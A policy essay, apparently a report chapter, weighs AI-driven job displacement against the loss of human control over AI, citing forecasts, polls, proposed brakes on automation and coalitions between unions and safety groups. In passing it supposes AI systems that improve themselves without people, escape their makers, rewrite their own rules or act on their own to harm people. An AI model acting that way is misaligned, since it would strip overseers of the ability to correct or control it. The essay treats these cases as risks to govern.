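Narayanan's argument holds "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan doesn't expect self-improvement in a laboratory to transform the economy quickly, since a new medical treatment would still need 10 to 15 years of trials. But in a September 2026 note, Narayanan argues that people stay in control partly because AI research still needs them at many points, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor alone, could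 end that control. Narayanan considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power, and also quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

AI's results in mathematics have weakened one part of Narayanan's case. In the July lecture, Narayanan argued that language models seemed nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of human science, except perhaps in a few narrow fields. By October, AI had produced the Millennium Prize solution that OpenAI published and had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. These results won't make insurers and hospitals reorganise any faster, but they make it less safe to assume that AI research will keep needing human creativity.

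### Why the fastest adopters may matter most

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they reply that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. For example, hospitals have been slow to install AI systems that predict sepsis, but many doctors started using AI on their own. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

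The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it works, so the 40 years that factories took to adapt are a poor guide to how quickly these companies will. Change can also be rapid without a sudden break. The project compares its forecast with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down.

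The two sides also disagree about how to measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours can be misleading, because an official could get a tariff policy from AI in one session. Biosecurity, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* emphasises, is a similar case, because one group could use AI to make a biological weapon however slowly everyone else adopted it.

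These replies are more convincing about control than about jobs. A doctor who consults ChatGPT is still employed, and an army could automate its most important decisions without visibly affecting unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that workers have decades to adapt, while the AI Futures Project is also right that people have much less time to settle who controls the most capable systems.

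How close AI is to improving itself remains uncertain. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is suspicious of METR's estimate, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

### A century of change in a decade

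If AI did speed up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, governments would have to make decisions faster than they ever have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

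If technological progress accelerated, people would still think and learn at the same speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its real pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Suppose a parliament takes two years to pass a law and another three to bring it into force. At ten times the usual pace, technology would make 50 years of progress in those five years, as if legislators in 1975 had written the rules for 2025.

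The European Union has already had a mild version of this problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. By 2025, she expected this within a year. The centre wants the EU to test its institutions against a scenario in which AI becomes able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years, rather than the usual assumption of 20 to 25. The test would show, for instance, whether benefit systems could cope if finance, administration and professional services all shed workers at once. It would cost little and be useful even if the scenario never happened.

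Governments could also use AI to make decisions faster and leave some problems for more capable AI to solve later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but argue that some problems will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust, and that some solutions work only if people agree on them beforehand. An agreement to share power is the clearest example of such a solution. While no company or country knows who will develop the most powerful AI, each has reason to accept limits that would also bind its rivals. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from agreeing.

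MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start work now on spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and on laws about the rights of digital beings. They also want developers to build AI tools that help people negotiate and judge evidence, so that the tools are ready before people urgently need them.

Narayanan's point about medical trials partly fits this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower progress where research needs long experiments, and the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Drug regulators might then have time to adjust, while those who oversee AI research would not.

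### Repairing mistakes while people can still demand it

Preparation is most valuable when nobody could correct a mistake later. If a retraining scheme fails, voters can demand a better one. But people who have lost the power to make such demands may not get a remedy even when everyone knows what went wrong.

A simple condition describes the difference:

*N + R < W*

It takes *N* years to notice a problem and *R* years to agree on a remedy and carry it out. For *W* years, the people harmed can still force the government or the owners of machines to act. If noticing takes two years and responding takes three, the people harmed need to keep that power for more than five years.

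In nineteenth-century Britain, *W* was effectively unlimited because employers kept needing workers. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive AGI scenario, wages collapse after about three years and machines can do every task after five. If nobody noticed the problem until wages fell, workers would have only two years left in which a strike could stop production, and the remedy would come too late. After that they could still vote, and if Leicht is right that institutions decay slowly, voting might work for many years, but they could no longer press their demands by striking.

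The same condition applies to control over AI, where *W* is the time during which people can still overrule the systems or do without them. If staff at the benefits office have forgotten how to work without AI, they may notice that the AI's decisions are wrong and still be unable to take over.

Governments can act on each part of the condition to improve their chances. Better statistics and audits shorten *N*, and laws prepared in advance shorten *R*. Slowing automation or AI development lengthens *W*. A delay also postpones cheaper goods and medical advances, but a government can usually end it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

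### What different brakes would slow

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. In the everyday sense of these words, a brake slows automation, a steer changes its direction (such as a tax credit for moving staff into new roles), a buffer softens its effects (such as unemployment benefit), and a shift changes the underlying arrangements (such as giving every citizen capital). All four could help, but only brakes give institutions more time to adapt.

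| Brake | What it slows | What can continue | How competition weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Replacing workers | AI research | Work moves to countries without the tax |
| Staged layoffs | Dismissals | Hiring freezes and AI research | New firms with few staff undercut older ones |
| Data-centre moratorium | Growth in computing power | More efficient use of existing chips | Companies build elsewhere |
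| Delayed training | The next generation of models | Use of current models and smaller experiments | Rivals catch up |
| Delayed release | Customers' use of new models | The developer's own use of them | Customers go to rivals |

A tax on automation might delay job displacement less than expected. If the cost of AI performance keeps falling at Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year, a tax that doubled the cost of running AI would delay AI becoming cheaper than a worker by just over three months. If costs only halved each year, the same tax would delay it by a year. The delay would be longer where the main expense is installing AI in a workplace, since that cost falls more slowly. A tax that rises with unemployment would have to rise very steeply to keep pace with a 13-fold annual fall.

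A rule on staged layoffs would require employers to spread dismissals over months or years, so that workers had time to find other jobs and towns did not lose a whole industry at once. But the American evidence from 2026 shows firms mostly hiring fewer people, which such a rule would not prevent. It could even discourage hiring, because each new employee would be harder to dismiss.

A moratorium on new data centres would affect both automation and AI development, because both need computing power. It could also hurt the workers it was meant to protect. In the earlier example, there are 20 machines, which can do 96 per cent of tasks, so the wage is 1. A moratorium that kept the number at 20 would hold the wage at 1, whereas five more machines would raise it to 25. The end of Engels' pause suggests the same thing, because British wages caught up only after owners had accumulated more capital.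 Slowing advances in what machines can do would give capital time to build up, and so would be better for wages than slowing growth in the number of machines.

This argument fails once machines can do every task. Even then, a limit on data centres could help people by keeping energy and land affordable, as Smith proposes. The limit would also slow the training of new models, so its overall effect on wages before machines can do every task depends on whether it slows training more than it slows the building of data centres.

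AI companies can directly slow the growth of AI capabilities by delaying their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

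In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that a six-week training delay at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Such a small effect is unsurprising if the company's other research and its rivals' training continue. The delay would give parliaments almost no extra time to legislate, though it may still be worthwhile for the security improvements it allows.

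Pausing release has a different effect from delaying training. Customers can't use an unreleased model to replace staff or write malicious software, so a pause delays both harms. But the developer can still use the model to build the next one, which is the loop that worries Narayanan. Anthropic's 14-day wait affects that loop, but only briefly.

Competition limits how long any company can hold back alone. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause halves its lead, and a pause of more than three months puts the rival ahead. After that, further waiting does little to slow the most advanced AI. This is probably one reason Anthropic supports rules to slow displacement only if they apply to every firm. A national law would solve the problem among firms in one country, but not between countries.

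How much that matters depends on what the law slows. A country could limit automation in its schools, hospitals and local government even if no other country did, because foreign competitors can't easily take over that work. Its call centres and software firms would be more exposed to that competition. A country that paused AI development alone would still face the risks from systems built elsewhere, including any that nobody could control. An international pause would only have to cover the very few companies that can train the most capable models, whereas a rule on layoffs has to cover every employer. But if one of those companies refused, it could undo most of what the others had gained by waiting.

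## Should one policy agenda cover both?

Job displacement and the loss of control over AI may need different safeguards, but governments could still plan for them together. Some researchers have argued for years against separating AI's present problems from its future ones. However, a combined programme might win fewer supporters than two separate ones and handle both problems worse.

### The case for joining the debates

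People who study AI's effects on society have often worked in two groups. One concentrates on immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each group has good reasons to follow the other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect the distant future, and people working on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, a labour ministry designing a new benefit could check whether it would still work if wages collapsed.

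Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the labels themselves cause confusion, because they combine four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. The answers don't always go together, as three concerns about automation show:

| Concern | AI required | Timing of effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
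|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for young office workers | Current | Now | Well documented, but the cause is disputed | Moderate |
| Officials who approve whatever AI recommends | Current | Could build up over decades | Uncertain | Extreme |
| An economy that doesn't need human work | Much more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Extreme |

Officials' reliance on AI is neither clearly a near-term issue nor clearly a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that this kind of ambiguity may lead researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current AI.

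The labels also lead people to answer claims the other side hasn't made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about it, though Bostrom had not said it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, they really disagreed about whether it was already important to work on the danger and whether that work was likely to help. Similarly, people can't use employment figures for 2026 to refute a warning about full automation, or use the warning to show that employment that year is worse than the figures indicate.

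*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a stronger reason to connect the debates. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a sudden, decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms could also accumulate until institutions can no longer survive a shock. In the paper's main scenario, AI has already spread disinformation and destabilised markets when a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Governments facing unrest at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

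Kasirzadeh counts job displacement among the social risks of AI, so on this view unemployment benefit might also help prevent a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that harms from existing AI could magnify other existential risks. This is possible, but so far researchers have described the mechanism but not measured it, and Kasirzadeh says they still need ways to tell when accumulated harm is becoming critical. The American towns that lost factories to Chinese imports suffered for many years, but the country did not collapse.

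Whittlestone makes a more direct connection in the essay on job displacement as an extreme risk. Even without a cyberattack or other sudden shock, people who did little of the economy's work could lose influence over it and eventually be unable to secure the resources they need to survive. This assumes that AI could do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms actually automated most valuable work, and that people couldn't keep high-level control of the result. Whittlestone calls these assumptions debatable but reasonable. The last assumption would be false in a country that ran its services like the benefits office with 50 auditors.

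Whittlestone also thinks that two groups who could work on this danger neglect it. People who worry about extreme risks may see jobs as outside their field, or assume that plenty of others are working on them. Most people who work on jobs focus on the hardship of individual workers. Since Whittlestone wrote this in 2025, AI companies have published several plans for an economy with little human work, so the subject now gets more attention. But these plans mostly deal with income. Anthropic, for example, made financial support the main focus of its economic framework because it considered this more tractable than preserving the dignity people find in work. Much less of the framework is about how people without jobs would keep political power.

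### The case for keeping them apart

A government that treated job loss and loss of control as one problem might think a basic income had solved both. But people could live comfortably on the payments while losing the ability to direct AI systems, and their comfort might make voters slow to object.

A government could also protect jobs in the hope of preserving people's power over the economy. National Nurses United, an American union with more than 225,000 members, insists that no technology affecting patient care should be introduced without union approval, as Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*. Such a rule could delay software that detects illness earlier, but it would also preserve some labour leverage, because a hospital that depends on its nurses can't ignore a strike. A law requiring every shop to employ human cashiers would raise prices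 and give people hardly any power over the economy, since shops could switch to self-service tills during a strike.

Some people who don't expect full automation would still support help for displaced workers. In a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect AI to change work over decades. Korinek and Amodei are among "the alarmed", and the investor Marc Andreessen is among "the excited", who expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. A legislator who agreed with Narayanan could vote for wage insurance as ordinary social policy but might reject it in a bill to prepare for the end of human work.

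One way round this is what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* recommends this approach. For example, trade unions and AI safety researchers could both support better statistics on automation, even if the unions wanted them for wage negotiations and the researchers wanted warning of a loss of control.

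Putting both causes in one campaign could still hurt the less popular one. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht expects jobs to dominate AI policy because voters notice unemployment and often vote on it, and parties have long campaigned on it. When executives announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI computing, they promised enormous changes to science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. If a joint bill ran into trouble, legislators might keep the help for workers and drop the rules on dangerous models.

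### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have the opposite worry, that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI causes now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

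Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe, AI causing immediate harm, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe had these effects:

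| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

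In general, people who read about catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, while their worry about immediate harm stayed about the same. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests a distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among their most pressing concerns.

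The experiments measured what people thought straight after reading a few headlines. People can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but parliamentary time is limited, so a day spent debating superintelligence leaves one day less for unemployment benefit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make existing harms less visible.

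Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried. Crowding out between institutions is therefore plausible but unproven, while the experiments give fairly good evidence that it doesn't happen in most people's minds.

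### What the polls show

Polls also suggest that Americans can hold both concerns at once. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave the same priority to promoting innovation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three. But 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

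Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and they would rather slow AI's development than stop it.

These answers don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose, because the AP-NORC poll let them call everything important. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The two polls are compatible, because concern about "human control" can cover a manager letting software dismiss staff as well as a machine escaping its makers. A campaign for human control would probably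 find more support than one about extinction, and some of its supporters would mainly be thinking of their own workplaces.

### How companies and governments divide the work

In June 2026, Anthropic published its economic framework alongside one on AI safety and called them "two sides of the same challenge". The safety framework proposes transparency, independent evaluation of models, and government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

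Anthropic presents the two frameworks together, but unemployment determines which economic measures apply, while the safety measures concern what AI systems can do. A model could be too dangerous to release when unemployment is 4 per cent, and office software that poses no safety risk could put a million people out of work. The frameworks overlap mainly on the pace of change. Blocking a model would also delay any layoffs it might cause, and Anthropic wants policymakers to consider how quickly firms adopt AI if it becomes a general substitute for workers. Officials responsible for the two frameworks would therefore need to talk to each other, even if they worked under different laws.

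Governments already divide the work. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions pays benefits, the Treasury is responsible for taxes, and the AI Security Institute tests models. This division makes sense because the work requires different expertise and has different deadlines. Someone who can find a security flaw in a model may know nothing about why claimants miss appointments. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A labour ministry should therefore have its schemes ready before the next recession, while a body that tests models has to finish testing before a dangerous one is released, regardless of the state of the economy.

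The drawback is that an important issue may end up with nobody responsible for it. Brookings' *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* noted, soon after ChatGPT appeared, that the frameworks international bodies were developing to assess AI's impact did not cover falling demand for labour. The benefits office whose 1,000 staff approve nearly everything could be missed in the same way. A labour ministry would see that nobody had lost a job, and a testing body might find nothing wrong with the model, so neither would have a reason to ask whether the staff were still making the decisions.

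Kasirzadeh calls this the risk fragmentation problem but doesn't propose a single agency to solve it. For sudden catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to controls on the spread of nuclear weapons. For harms that accumulate, the recommendation is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Someone can argue strongly for linking the two kinds of risk and still favour separate institutions, provided they exchange information.

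### Where unions and AI safety groups agree

Unions and AI safety groups have worked together several times. Supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most advanced models, sought help from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members AI could replace. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Later, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, both signed a letter urging Congress to act on AI, as did the Economic Policy Institute. The AFL-CIO's technology institute and a national teachers' union also support the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its first two headings, "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power", are about control, but its supporters also mention the good of American workers.

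Unions have their own reasons to care about control. Garekar reports that the AFL-CIO wants guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts, and a ban on automating decisions to hire, fire or discipline people. Journalists won an arbitration case that forced the owner of Politico, a news website, to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had produced error-filled reports that no editor had checked. In that case, a labour agreement kept people in charge of what a machine published, though only at one company.

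The groups disagree most clearly about data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on building them, which would slow AI development. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that union leaders oppose it, and that the building trades especially see data centres as a source of well-paid work. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, thinks companies can build data centres responsibly. For these unions, slowing AI conflicts with protecting their members' jobs.

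Campaigners also disagree about whether to form a broader alliance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organised groups will shape whatever laws Congress passes, and that concern about jobs brings far more people to a protest than concern about extinction. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Leicht fears that a popular movement would take up everyone's grievances, drop extreme risks and damage the safety community's reputation for expertise. Leicht also sees problems with the alternatives, because siding with technology companies would expose safety groups to a public backlash against AI, and siding with nobody could leave them without enough support to pass anything costly.

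### A measure that could serve both

People with very different concerns already support public reporting on how organisations use AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), conducted in March, 76 per cent of Americans said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to employees and consult them about it. US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed a law to track job losses from AI, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

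Whether reporting would help with both problems depends on what organisations have to report. A count of jobs lost to AI would miss the benefits office whose staff approve almost everything. A more useful form might ask four questions:

| Question | Use for displaced workers | Use for human control |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did you hire, dismiss or not replace? | Helps governments find where jobs are disappearing | Very little |
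| Which tasks does AI do? | Helps colleges decide what to teach | Helps regulators find essential services that rely on AI |
| How often do staff reject the AI's recommendation? | Gives unions early notice that a job is losing its responsibility | Helps auditors find staff who no longer check decisions |
| How long could you work without AI? | Very little | Helps governments judge whether people could take over again |

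A single form covering both issues could save employers from answering two sets of questions, and would reveal either problem sooner. However, a firm may not know whether it would have hired more people without AI, and most of the effect on jobs so far has appeared in hiring. Small firms would also find the questions burdensome, so a government could start with large employers and public bodies.

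An ordinary employer's form would also miss how far AI companies let their models build the next ones, which may matter most for control. These companies would need separate rules, and probably inspectors with access to confidential records. Anthropic let METR see such evidence in 2026 but redacted much of it from the public report. Reporting alone would not give anyone the power to act on the answers. A union could use them in negotiations straight away, but a citizen who learned that a ministry could no longer work without AI would still need parliament to act.

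### A measure that serves only one

Wage insurance helps displaced workers but has no effect on who controls AI. A clerk who lost a job at the benefits office and took a lower-paid one would get the same wage top-up whether auditors could still overrule the office's AI or the AI had begun to rewrite its own rules.

Wage insurance would be worth having even if machines never took over most work. One reason to legislate for it separately is that a displaced clerk needs the money within weeks, while an international agreement on human control of AI could take years to negotiate.
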